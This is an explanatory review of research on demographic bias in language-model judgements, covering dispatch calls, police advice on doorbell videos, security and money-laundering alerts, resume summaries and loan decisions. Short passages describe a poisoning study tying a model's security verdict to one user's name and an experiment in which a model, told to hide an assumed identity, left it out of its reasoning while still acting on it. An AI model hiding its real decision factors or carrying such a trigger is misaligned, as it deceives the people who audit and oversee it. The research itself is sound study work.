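Each call had two versions. In five calls, one version gave a person Islamic dress or a Muslim name, and the other gave no sign of religion. In five more, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or didn't mention race. In the last five, the caller, victim or suspect was a woman in one version and a man in the other. The prompt included an instruction to consider only the incident. Each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

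Six of the calls described violence in progress, such as a hostage-taking, a stabbing or a street fight. In those calls, the cue shifted the average priority by only 0.015 levels. In the other nine, which included reports of an abandoned bag, a man loitering near a monument and a stolen bicycle, the shift was 0.207 levels, equivalent to about one call in five moving by a whole level. Both figures average the size of the shifts regardless of direction, so rises and falls don't cancel out.

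Some shifts were much larger than the average. In 34 of the 330 combinations of model, call and language, the priority shifted by at least half a level, and all 34 involved the nine less clear-cut calls.

The next table gives the average size of the shift for each cue, in levels.

| Cue | English | Mandarin | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic dress or Muslim name, compared with none | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.193 |
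| Woman compared with man | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.117 |
| "Black man" compared with no mention of race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.082 |

Religion had the largest effect, but its direction depended on the call. When a man left a backpack at a subway station and hurried away, the Muslim version received a higher priority, by 0.385 levels in English and 0.227 in Mandarin. When a man with a backpack stood near a monument for half an hour, the Muslim version received a lower priority, by 0.233 levels in English and 0.261 in Mandarin. A few models accounted for most of that drop. Claude rated the Muslim version 1.67 levels lower in English and two levels lower in Mandarin, equivalent to a drop from BRAVO to OMEGA.

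Gender had a more consistent effect. Models gave a woman followed home at night a higher priority than a man, by 0.267 levels in English and 0.368 in Mandarin, and no model ranked the man higher in either language. They also gave a neighbour's bruises higher priority when the neighbour was a woman.

Only two of the five calls showed a clear effect of race. In English, describing a drunk man outside a bar as Black raised the priority by 0.116 levels, while describing a man who had followed the caller home as Black lowered it by 0.220. Guey and colleagues cite research that found human dispatchers biased towards greater urgency. A lower priority may spare an innocent man an encounter with the police, but it also leaves a frightened caller waiting longer, so it isn't obvious whom the shift harms.

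Gender effects were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and race effects were about half as large. The average over all three cues was almost the same in the two languages (0.133 and 0.128), so an audit that reported only the average would miss these differences. The Mandarin calls also used Chinese streets and institutions, so language may not be the only cause.

### Does ambiguity explain the difference?

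Guey and colleagues sorted the calls into two groups after seeing the results, so the contrast between 0.015 and 0.207 is partly circular, and the tiny p-value they report for it means little. The grouping isn't arbitrary, because the six calls with small shifts all involve violence in progress. But violence in progress is both clear and serious, and either feature could explain the small shifts.

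A clearly harmless call would help to separate the two. The researchers intended one call, about a woman asking shoppers for directions, to be rated OMEGA, the lowest priority. But it was in the group with large shifts, and models tended to give the Muslim version a lower priority than the neutral one. Some models must therefore have rated the neutral version above OMEGA, so a call that looks clear to a person may not be clear to a model.

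*AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's later judgements, reports a similar mismatch. Judgements shifted most on items that its author had labelled ambiguous, yet the model had given the same answer in every baseline run for 79 percent of those items. A better measure of ambiguity would be how much a model's own answers vary when the record contains no cue.

In *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026) avoided the circularity by deciding in advance how much information each student description would contain. Some descriptions gave only vague impressions, while others gave grades and attendance. Six models answered questions about the students, such as how ambitious a college to recommend, on a four-point scale. Stating the student's race and gender, social class or immigrant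 background shifted the answers by an average of 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete ones.

This is better support for the hypothesis, although it comes from school counselling rather than judgements of danger. In the loan tests, too, adding financial details usually reduced the effect of race.

Human dispatchers also find unclear calls harder to classify. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis of about 515,000 police calls in which dispatchers' classifications were 93 percent accurate for incidents in progress and 83 percent accurate for others. Unclear calls may also be common. In the figures Guey and colleagues cite for the original dispatch scale, 46 percent of calls are DELTA and almost none are ECHO, so more than half are below the level at which the models' ratings were stable, but many of those are probably routine rather than ambiguous.

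### Weaknesses of the dispatch test

With only five calls per cue, one call can change a model's average a lot. Claude's average shift for religion was 0.433 levels, the largest of any model, but it falls to about 0.08 without the monument call. A ranking that depends so heavily on one invented call is weak evidence of how the models would perform in a real dispatch centre.

The race and religion tests compare versions that include a cue with versions that don't, so any added description might have had the same effect, for example by making a suspect easier to find. The gender test is easier to interpret because both versions state a gender.

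The choice of cue can change the apparent direction of bias. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), the result from a single race cue disagreed with the majority of cues in 32.4 percent of cases, and results from dialect disagreed especially often. Real callers often reveal their background through the way they speak, but Guey and colleagues tested only explicit descriptions and names.

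The 30 runs also give an effective sample size closer to 10 than 30. The researchers combined each call with ten trivial openings and closings, such as "Hi, can you hear me?", and used each combination three times. They set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely token every time, so three identical prompts should get nearly identical answers.

If so, the p-values for the two English race results rise from 0.002 and 0.001 to roughly 0.07 and 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A test that used the pairing might be more sensitive, but Guey and colleagues treated the two sets of ratings as unrelated. Claude's two-level shift is too large for this correction to matter.

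### Doorbell videos and the advice to call the police

An earlier study by Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, used 928 real videos from 2019 that owners of Amazon Ring cameras had shared online. The researchers showed GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether the police should be called. Human annotators had found that 39.4 percent of the videos showed a theft or break-in, or an attempt at one.

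The models often recommended calling the police even when they hadn't identified a crime. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police about 45 percent of the time. Claude recommended it about as often, although only 12.3 percent of its answers said that a crime was happening. GPT-4 refused most requests about the police and recommended calling them in 20 percent of the rest. In one case, it answered that a person standing at a door with some papers wasn't committing a crime, then advised calling the police because the person might be stealing mail.

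Many of these recommendations were for videos in which the annotators had seen no crime either. For these videos, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9 percent of its answers, Gemini in 38.5 percent and Claude in 43.0 percent.

Jain and colleagues report that skin tone did not influence whether the models recommended calling the police. Their regression adjusts for the activity, the time of day, the person's gender and the neighbourhood. It shows one small exception, which is that Gemini was about 6 percentage points less likely to recommend calling the police for a dark-skinned person, apparently because it gave more ambiguous answers. After the same adjustments, GPT-4 and Gemini recommended calling the police less often in neighbourhoods with more white residents. The prompt didn't state the location, so the models could only have picked up this difference from the images. Night-time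 footage had a larger effect, raising the chance of a recommendation by 33 to 48 percentage points.

The neighbourhood result is weak evidence of bias because it compares different videos rather than two versions of the same video. GPT-4's estimate comes from only the 257 videos for which it gave an answer. Gemini's pattern also depends on the adjustment. Among videos with an annotated crime, Gemini recommended calling the police more often in mostly white areas (64.7 percent) than in others (51.8 percent).

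These videos don't clearly support the ambiguity hypothesis either. When no crime had occurred, each model recommended calling the police about equally often in white and minority areas. The rates differed only for videos that showed a crime, where the evidence should have been stronger. But the models seldom identified the crimes, so those videos may have been just as ambiguous to them.

No later study appears to have repeated this test with newer models, so the findings are mainly of historical interest. The closest recent work, *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026), tested four systems on 27 British recordings from cameras worn by police officers. Even the best system overall attributed 27.7 percent of utterances to the wrong speaker, and 13.6 percent of the events it reported had no support in the recording. The annotators didn't label race or gender, so the study can't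 show whether such errors affect some groups more than others.

### Names and locations in network alerts

A model sorting alerts like the invented one about the contractor's account "m.hosseini" might be given the username, the device, the time, the event, the rule that triggered the alert and an IP address, which gives an approximate location. It may also be able to search for more, as in the test environment that Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built for *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. There, a model could look up related alerts, search for a username or an IP address, and check for rare combinations of activity.

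A person's origin could affect the judgement at several of these points. The username may contain a name that suggests where the person is from. The IP address may place the login abroad, and an ordinary working day in another time zone may look like suspicious activity at night. A surname is not evidence of an intrusion, but a login from a country where the company has no staff is, even though it correlates with national origin.

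Some security teams already use models on this kind of information. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in security operations centres. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had deployed a model to sort "impossible traveller" alerts, which are triggered when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Interviewees had also seen models flag emails as phishing because of broken English or foreign-language patterns. These can be signs of fraud, but they also appear in honest emails from people writing in a second language.

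Names alone can affect a model's choices in other tasks. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (*Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) had six locally run models complete sentences by choosing between two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models preferred names that were less stereotypically male, older, more popular and whiter, though race had the weakest effect of the four. But choosing a name for a sentence is very different from judging a security event, and many usernames contain only an initial and a surname.

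No published experiment appears to have tested for group bias by giving a model the same network alert under different names or countries of origin. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) showed that fine-tuning, or further training for a particular task, can tie a model's verdict to one user's name while making the model more accurate than the untuned version.

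The people Thurner and colleagues interviewed were less interested in bias than in most other risks. One said that a technical system isn't biased unless somebody builds the bias in, but the hiring and loan tests contradict this.

### Bias and general error

Existing tests of alert sorting measure how often a model is wrong, but not whether its mistakes affect some groups more than others. One test in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used 50 alerts about real attacks and 50 false alarms. Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified all the attacks and mistook 4 false alarms for threats, while GPT-4o-mini mistook 18 false alarms for threats.

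Neither result shows whether the model is biased. GPT-4o-mini may rate alerts as suspicious equally often for every group. Claude misjudged only 4 of the 50 false alarms, or 8 percent, but if 5 of the 50 had come from one group and all 4 errors had been among them, the error rate for that group would be 80 percent.

Tsegai and colleagues found that models can also dismiss alerts too readily. They tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to attacks, using five common ways of organising an investigation. The model missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts. Empty searches were a major part of the problem, because four of the five methods dismissed at least 88 percent of attack alerts when a search for further evidence returned nothing. The researchers then designed a system that challenges each proposed decision and requires stronger evidence before it dismisses an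 alert. With the same model, this system missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts.

An error like this could affect groups unequally even if the model ignored names. If a company keeps fewer records on contractors than on employees, searches about contractors will come back empty more often. Comparing error rates for the two groups would reveal that problem, but swapping the username would not.

These benchmarks would suit the missing test because they use recorded attacks, so the correct answer to each alert is known. This is rarely true of loan or job applications. An auditor could change only the account names throughout the logs, run the model again and compare the rates of false alarms and missed attacks. Ambiguous alerts would be the most useful to include. Tsegai and colleagues note that many alerts come from legitimate activity that matches a suspicious pattern, so the model can dismiss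 them safely only after checking the local context.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the action that follows. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that locking an account by mistake is "not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. Most interviewees preferred models to err on the side of false alarms, since a missed attack can be so damaging. But if models flag borderline cases because of a name or a foreign login, the same employees could be locked out repeatedly.

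The risk is greater when no analyst checks the alert first. In the forum posts that Nath and colleagues analysed, people associated more autonomous handling of alerts with products made for security work than with general-purpose models.

### Money-laundering alerts

Banks use software to look for signs of money laundering, and most of its alerts turn out to be harmless. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert. The model can use the customer's profile, previous alerts, and transaction details, including the other parties and where the money went. To check its reasoning, the researchers change a relevant fact, such as a link to a high-risk business partner, and see whether the recommendation changes as it should. The changes they describe don't include the customer's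 name or nationality, but the same method could test those.

A foreign connection is harder to rule out as evidence here, because banks should consider it under official guidance. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, point out that a new account with cross-border payments may belong to a money launderer, a foreign student or a temporary resident.

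Researchers tested three conventional machine-learning models, not language models, on simulated transactions and measured how the predictions changed when they altered the sender's country. The model that gained the most accuracy from information about countries and customer behaviour also relied most directly on the country. The researchers assigned countries to the simulated accounts using bank names and currencies, so the results can't show which real customers are more likely to face an unjustified investigation.

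## Summaries that describe equal candidates differently

A hiring manager with 300 applications may read only a model's three-line summary of each. Such a summary can help or harm an applicant even if every fact in it is correct.

### Two accurate summaries of one resume

Here are two invented summaries of Latoya Booker's application to be a claims assistant.

> The applicant handled customer calls for two years and now serves customers at a pharmacy. She has an associate degree. Her experience is a strong foundation for claims work.

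> The applicant is a pharmacy cashier, a job she took after five months out of work. She previously worked in a call centre. She would need training before handling claims.

Every fact in both summaries is on her resume. The first omits the gap in employment, while the second omits the degree and the length of the call-centre job. The first opens with her most relevant experience and the second with her least relevant. Each ends with a reasonable judgement of how well she fits. The part of a summary that makes this kind of judgement is its evaluative framing. A model that tended to write the first version for one group and the second for another would be biased without writing anything false.

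Models often slant summaries even when no demographic cue is involved. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or older models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labelled each review and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed between review and summary in 14.5 to 34.5 percent of cases, most often from positive to neutral.

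The models also favoured the beginning of a text. Between 5.4 and 7.6 percent of the review summaries were clearly closer in content to the first third of the review than to the middle. Resumes usually start with the latest job, so the same bias would hurt applicants like Booker, whose earlier job is more relevant.

### Name swaps compared with repeated runs

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, tested whether an applicant's name affects how a model summarises their resume. They built 1,073 synthetic resumes from anonymised career histories and official American descriptions of job tasks, most of them in five versions with different tasks. They paired each version with three real job postings and eight names, one for each of two genders in four groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). Four models from 2024 summarised every combination twice, producing 982,656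 summaries.

Each summary had to have four sentences. The first three could contain only facts from the resume, and the fourth explained how the applicant's experience suited the job. The models had to refer to each person as "the applicant" or "they", and did so in almost all the summaries. A name could therefore affect a summary only by changing which facts and words the model chose.

The researchers used the second run as a noise baseline. Let $s(r,k)$ be the score of a sentence written for name $r$ in run $k$. They compared two differences:

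$$\text{rerun} = |s(r,1) - s(r,2)| \qquad \text{name swap} = |s(r,k) - s(r',k)|$$

They called a difference large if it was bigger than 95 percent of the rerun differences, then counted how often swapping names produced a large difference. If names had no effect, this would happen about 5 percent of the time.

On average, names made almost no difference to the summaries. Average length varied between groups by less than one word, and average sentiment by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

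Large differences were more common. The researchers scored the fourth sentence for agency, or how much it presents the applicant as taking initiative. When Gemma, a small Google model, received a white woman's name instead of an Asian man's, the agency score changed by a large amount in 9.6 percent of cases, nearly twice the rerun rate. Increases and decreases were almost equally common. The highest rate for any pair of groups was 1.76 times the rerun rate in Llama and 1.51 times in Qwen, but only 1.06 times in GPT-4o-mini.

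Summaries with similar wording can get very different scores. In one pair that Llama wrote for a chief executive's job, the Asian woman's summary mentioned "the ability to direct staff" and scored 0.08 for agency, while the Black man's mentioned "staff management" and scored 0.90. The second measure, subjectivity, is even cruder. One sentence went from the lowest possible score to the highest when it described the listed tasks as "key responsibilities of the role".

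Nghiem and colleagues' figures on wording don't clearly support their conclusion that the instability lies mainly in the fourth, evaluative sentence. In all four models, swapping names reduced word overlap, compared with a rerun, slightly more in the third sentence than in the fourth. The factual sentences stayed close to the resume, and the kinds of task they mentioned shifted by less than two percentage points. But the researchers measured agency and subjectivity only in the fourth sentence, so they can't show that it varied more than the others on those measures.

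It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from race. Large changes were less common between two names from the same racial group, which Nghiem and colleagues take as a sign that the demographic contrast matters. However, they used only one surname per group (Yang, Washington, Vazquez or Schwartz), so swaps within a group changed only the first name, while swaps between groups changed both. The study has no control, such as a swap between two white men with different surnames, to separate the effect of race from the effect of changing more text.

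In 72 to 88 percent of the cases where swapping the name changed the summary a lot, rerunning the model with the same name also changed it a lot. Some of this overlap is built into the method, because one oddly worded sentence differs both from its own rerun and from the sentences for other names. Summaries tended to be less stable for resumes that listed more jobs, perhaps because those resumes give a model more to choose from.

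The researchers suggest running a summary twice under the same name as an easy way to find fragile cases. They estimate that this would catch about three quarters of them, but they count a case as caught if any of the eight names produced a large change between runs. An employer who reruns the summary under only the applicant's own name would probably catch fewer.

### Scoring the summaries with another model

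To test whether these differences could affect hiring, Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rate each applicant's fit for the job from 1 to 10. The models rated 5,000 sets of eight versions, and each rating was based on the resume, the evaluative sentence alone or the full summary.

When GPT-4o-mini read the resumes, white men averaged 5.50 and Black and Hispanic women 5.66. This small bias resembles the preference for Black applicants and women in the yes-or-no hiring tests. The gap between the highest and lowest group fell from 0.17 points (before rounding) with the resumes to 0.04 with Gemma's evaluative sentences and 0.02 with its full summaries. One likely reason is that the resumes showed the applicants' names and the summaries didn't.

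The scores for individual applicants still varied. If $k$ of the eight versions score at least 6, the share of name pairs that fall on opposite sides of that cutoff is

$$\frac{k(8-k)}{28}$$

If three of the eight versions score above the cutoff, for example, 15 of the 28 pairs are split. The table shows the averages for summaries that Gemma wrote. "Spread" is the difference between the highest and lowest of the eight scores.

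| Judge | What it read | Average spread | Spread of 2 or more | Pairs split by the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Resume | 0.53 | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 0.74 | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Full summary | 0.47 | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Resume | 0.35 | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 0.71 | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Full summary | 0.42 | 8.3% | 4.4% |

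Nghiem and colleagues describe this as directional bias being replaced by instability. That description fits the results for the evaluative sentence, although the average spread doubled only when Gemma was the judge. Some directional bias remained, since five of six tests on Gemma's evaluative sentences still showed significant but tiny differences between groups.

The full summary is closer to what a manager would read, and it was about as stable as the resume, but the evaluative sentence could outweigh the facts in some cases. In the tenth of cases where that sentence's agency score varied most, 15.2 percent of full summaries had a spread of two points or more, compared with 7.2 percent of the same applicants' resumes.

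Names may have caused little of this instability. In GPT-4o-mini's summaries, name swaps changed the framing hardly more than reruns did. Yet when GPT-4o-mini judged its own evaluative sentences, the average spread was 0.80, slightly more than for Gemma's. Much of the spread could therefore be ordinary variation between summaries that would have occurred even with the same name on all eight versions. The researchers report no same-name baseline for the scores.

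### Differences by race, and the effect of a missing line break

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how six models summarize resumes with Black or white, male or female names. They measured each summary's readability, reading time, positivity and subjectivity, and whether it showed the person in a good light. They report that summaries differed by race up to 20 percent of the time and by gender up to 3 percent.

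Like the 85 percent figure for white names in text matching, these percentages are shares of statistical tests, not of summaries. Each model's figure for race comes from 80 tests, one for every combination of property, prompt setting and pair of groups. A figure of 20 percent means that 16 of those tests found a significant average difference, which may be small. Seshadri and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they write that 20 percent of candidates could be described less favourably.

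The 20 percent figure also comes from resumes in which the researchers changed more than the name. In one example, Latoya Williams mentors at Black Girls Code and Heather Williams at Girls Who Code. Accurate summaries of these two resumes could differ just because the activities differ.

To check that such differences matter to readers, the researchers had six recruitment professionals compare 200 pairs of summaries. Most had preferences, such as for summaries that included numbers, and all five measures detected the differences. But the researchers had made these summaries differ on purpose, so the check doesn't show that recruiters would notice the differences caused by a name.

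Names had a much larger effect on retrieval, the shortlisting of resumes by text-matching models. Changing the race or gender suggested by the name on a top-five resume pushed it out of the top five 46 percent of the time. Swapping one name for another from the same group had a similar effect. In Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73 percent of resumes out of the top five. Many of the resumes were similar, so a tiny change in score could reorder them.

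The retrieval test therefore has the control that both summary tests lack, and it suggests that much of the apparent sensitivity to race and gender is sensitivity to any edit. But that doesn't explain all of the differences between groups. In Mistral's model, 63 percent of top-five resumes fell out of the top five when a man's name was changed to a woman's, compared with 28 percent for the opposite change. White men were the largest group in the model's top tenth of resumes for 73 percent of job postings. In Cohere's model, white women were the largest group for 48 percent of postings and Black men for 4 percent. An employer normally uses only one such model, so applicants would face that model's bias.

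### Does instability wrong anyone?

If no group does worse on average, it isn't obvious that an unstable model treats anyone unjustly. An employer with ten equally good applicants and one interview has to turn nine away, and drawing lots would be fair. People are erratic too. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* cites figures showing that Colombian asylum applicants in Miami were almost 17 times more likely to be allowed to stay with the most lenient judge than with the strictest. In the article's simulations, biased advice affected decisions most when it was free of noise, so a consistently biased model may do more harm than an erratic one.

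However, an employer who draws lots knows that the result is luck, while a manager who reads that someone has "a strong foundation for claims work" will take it as information about the applicant. The applicant who got the weaker summary can't challenge it, since nothing in it is false.

The harm could also accumulate if many employers use the same model. If it reacts to a name in the same way each time, the same person could lose out repeatedly instead of having a fresh chance with each employer. Nghiem and colleagues cite the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that systematic arbitrary exclusion is harmful even if it favours no group. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes one vendor's tools that shut the same people out of jobs wherever they applied. Those tools made recommendations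 instead of writing summaries, and some applicants may have been rejected repeatedly because they were weak candidates.

The strength of Booker's complaint depends on what caused the change. She can complain of unequal treatment if she would have received the better summary under another name, but if simply running the model again would have produced it, her complaint is that the employer relied on an unreliable tool. The results on reruns suggest that the second case is more common. In both cases it would help to generate several summaries and have a person review any that disagree, although this would not remove a slant that appears every time.

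### How people act on slanted output

Neither summary study measured whether slanted summaries change people's hiring decisions, but there is some evidence from shopping. *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, a news release from the University of California San Diego, reports that people were 32 percent more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The summaries had changed the sentiment of 26.5 percent of the reviews. Choosing a product is very different from choosing an employee, but the experiment shows that a summary can change what its readers do.

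The best evidence on hiring concerns recommendations. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) gives the full report of the University of Washington experiment, in which 528 people each had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Only four candidates were well qualified, and two of those were white, so choosing three good candidates meant favouring either the white or the non-white ones. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner.

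| Simulated AI | Recommendations that favoured white candidates | Estimated chance that people chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | none given | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Extreme bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Extreme bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

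Participants' choices matched moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly. They mostly followed extreme bias too, although the university's press account suggested that they resisted obvious bias. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor often followed them when the recommendations favoured non-white candidates. Taking a test of unconscious associations before screening seemed to make choices about 13 percent less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was significant.

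The study's design probably makes the AI look more influential than it would be in ordinary hiring. The four main candidates were equally good, so following the recommendation did not mean choosing a weaker one, and participants had only about a minute for each. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared lists of candidates on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched by hand produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's. More deliberation by recruiters led to fairer results. A reviewer with enough time may correct some of a model's bias, but the two studies differ in too many ways to show that time explains their different results.

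The wording of the advice can also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis, and asked them to choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Without AI advice, participants were no more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men than for other men.

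Some participants then received advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. When the model told them whether to call the police or send medical help, the odds that clinicians called the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for white men, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 61 percent. For Muslim men, the odds were 1.49 times as high as for men whose religion wasn't mentioned. Participants who weren't clinicians showed similar effects.

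When the same model only flagged a risk of violence, neither group showed a significant bias. Adam and colleagues conclude that a flag leaves people free to use their own judgement. The evidence is strongest for non-clinicians' decisions about Muslim men, where the odds ratio was 1.72 with a direct recommendation and 0.83 with a flag. For clinicians' decisions about Black men, the margins of error for the two kinds of advice overlap heavily, so the difference could be due to chance.

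A slanted summary may be harder to resist than a flag. Participants in the crisis experiment could compare the flag with a description of the call that the model hadn't written, but a manager who reads only a summary has no independent account of the candidate to compare it with.

The crisis experiment comes closest to a test of security alerts, but it varied the model's advice, not the summary. None of these studies changed a name in a loan file or network alert and compared the model's summaries, though the same method would work for both. In the invented loan file, an auditor could check whether the note to the loan officer mentions the late payment before the income. For the contractor's account, the auditor could check whether the model calls copying 1,900 files "unusual" under one username and "suspicious" under another.

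## Stated reasons that leave out what changed the decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they decide. That reasoning can omit whatever changed the decision even when every stated reason is accurate, so a loan officer can check each reason against the file and still miss the omission.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, judged two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one and approved the other, and its reasoning never cited religion. It discussed the debt-to-income ratio, which was the same in both. The model treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern when it rejected the application, but decided that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed it when it approved the other version.

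Someone who read only one of these explanations would have little reason to object, since reasonable lenders can disagree about how much debt is too much. Even comparing the two proves little, because the researchers let the model pick its words partly at random, so it might have given different answers to the same application. The evidence comes from the full set of applications, in which the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Judging from the published figures, about two thirds of the flips favoured applicants from minority religions and a third went the other way.

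### What counts as an unverbalised bias

Arcuschin and colleagues set two conditions. Let $D^+$ be the discordant pairs in which the model accepts only the version with more of some factor, and $D^-$ those in which it accepts only the version with less. McNemar's test must first show a significant imbalance between $D^+$ and $D^-$. The reasoning must also seldom cite the factor in those pairs:

$$\frac{\text{discordant pairs whose reasoning cites the factor}}{|D^+| + |D^-|} \le 0.3$$

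A response cites a factor if it uses that factor to justify the decision, whether by name, in a paraphrase or by implication. Merely repeating the applicant's religion from the file doesn't count. Claude gave religion as a reason in 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision flipped.

"Bias" is purely descriptive here. If late payments consistently lowered approvals but the reasoning rarely cited them, that would count as bias, even though lenders have good reason to consider late payments. The definition excludes decisions that flip inconsistently, however badly the reasoning explains the flips.

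The definition also does not imply that the model lied. A lie is a statement the speaker believes to be false, and each of Claude's explanations could be accurate about the file.

For a model to conceal a factor, something must keep that factor out of its reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues induced concealment in a side experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo. When they told the model to answer political questions as a Republican, its reasoning cited that identity 18 percent of the time. When they also told it to hide the identity, the figure fell to zero, but the model still agreed with the propositions 23.4 percentage points more often than it did without the role. The loan prompts contained no such instruction. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models had little control over what their reasoning showed, which makes deliberate concealment a less likely explanation for models of that period.

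Most omissions are harmless, because no short explanation can mention everything in a file. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a harmful omission by a model comparing two job candidates. The model cited problem-solving skills, but over 100 trials it preferred the female candidate even when the candidates' genders were swapped. Only repeated tests with the genders changed can show whether an explanation has left out a factor like this or is merely brief.

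### How the automated search works

A conventional audit tests the factors that its designers thought of. Arcuschin and colleagues had a language model propose the factors instead:

1. Software groups the applications into ten clusters by content and picks three from each.
2. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 applications and lists factors that might sway a biased evaluator. It doesn't see any of the tested model's answers.
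3. GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of each application for each factor, one with more of it and one with less or none.
4. GPT-5.2 rates up to 100 of these pairs per factor, from 1 to 5, on whether only the intended factor changed. A factor stays in if at least three quarters of its pairs score 4 or 5.
5. The tested model judges the original applications. If its reasoning cites a factor in more than 30 percent of them, the researchers drop that factor.
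6. The tested model judges the paired versions, starting with 200 applications and adding more at each stage. GPT-5-mini checks the discordant pairs for citations, and the 30 percent limit applies again.

Checking the results after every stage gives chance more opportunities to produce a false alarm. The method therefore demands much stronger evidence early on. If $z$ is the number of standard deviations required with all the data, the threshold for the p-value after a fraction $t$ of the data is

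$$\alpha_t = 2\left(1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a final threshold of 0.001, $z$ is 3.29. Halfway through, a factor needs 4.65 standard deviations, or a p-value of about 0.000003. The researchers also abandon a factor when its estimated chance of reaching significance falls below 1 percent. The two rules together cut the cost by about a third.

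For Claude's loan decisions, the filters removed all but three of the 256 factors that o3 proposed, leaving ethnicity, race and religion. The researchers first removed duplicates and badly isolated changes, which left 152 factors. Claude cited 127 of these too often in its reasoning for them to qualify, and another 22 had no significant effect.

Because o3 works from the applications themselves, it can propose factors that no auditor listed, such as grammatical errors or an informal tone. It can still miss some factors, which the method then never tests. The search found gender and race, which is unsurprising because the prompt told o3 to pay special attention to protected attributes.

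To test the method, the researchers instructed a Google model to apply particular biases. The search found 34 of 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 that appeared openly in the model's reasoning. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini misclassified ordinary financial reasoning as a mention of the bias. The main study cost about $5,000, or $97 for each bias it reported.

### Hiring and loan results for seven models

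The hiring task paired 1,336 resumes with a software engineering job. The resumes came from an earlier study in which hiring rationales had also stayed neutral while decisions shifted. The loan task used 2,500 artificial applications written in the first person. In the table, each number is the advantage in percentage points. A range means several versions of the same test passed. A dash means the search reported no unverbalised bias.

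| Model | Hiring: women | Hiring: Black candidates | Loans: women | Loans: minority race, ethnicity or religion | Loans: fluent English | Loans: formal tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 | 2.1 | – | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – | – | – | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – | 2.7–2.8 | – | 2.1 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 | 1.5–1.7 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 | 2.1 | – | – | – |
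| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 | 2.2 | 2.0–2.2 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 | – | 3.7–6.0 | – | – |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race, ethnicity or religion favoured the minority group. The same was true in a third task, university admissions. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that post-training may have overcorrected for older biases, but they have no direct evidence for this.

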